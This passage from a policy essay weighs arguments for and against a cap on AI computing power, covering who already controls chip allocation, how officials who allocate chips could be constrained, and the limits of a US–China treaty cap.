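Supporters also point out that power over compute is already concentrated. During the shortage, Nvidia and TSMC decide which customers get chips first, and a few cloud companies own much of the stock. Even without a cap, the draft export rule of March 2026 would have given the US government broad control over whether other countries could build large AI data centres. AI systems that replaced most workers and soldiers could also make a dictatorship easier to establish, so slowing their development might protect democracy. These are fair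 points, but a cap could still make matters worse, because scarcer chips would be more valuable and the officials who allocate them would have more influence.

The danger depends a good deal on how much freedom those officials have. An agency that chose which companies got chips could do far more harm than one that auctioned permits to any qualified buyer and published the results. Congress could set an end date, let companies challenge the agency's decisions in court and forbid it to consider what a buyer says or whom it supports. An auction would still favour the richest companies, so Congress might also limit how many permits one company can hold.

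An international cap would be harder to restrain. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, neither the United States nor China could unilaterally use a cap against the other. That would do little to reassure countries with no seat on the treaty's council, and the two governments might both like having everyone else depend on them for computing power.
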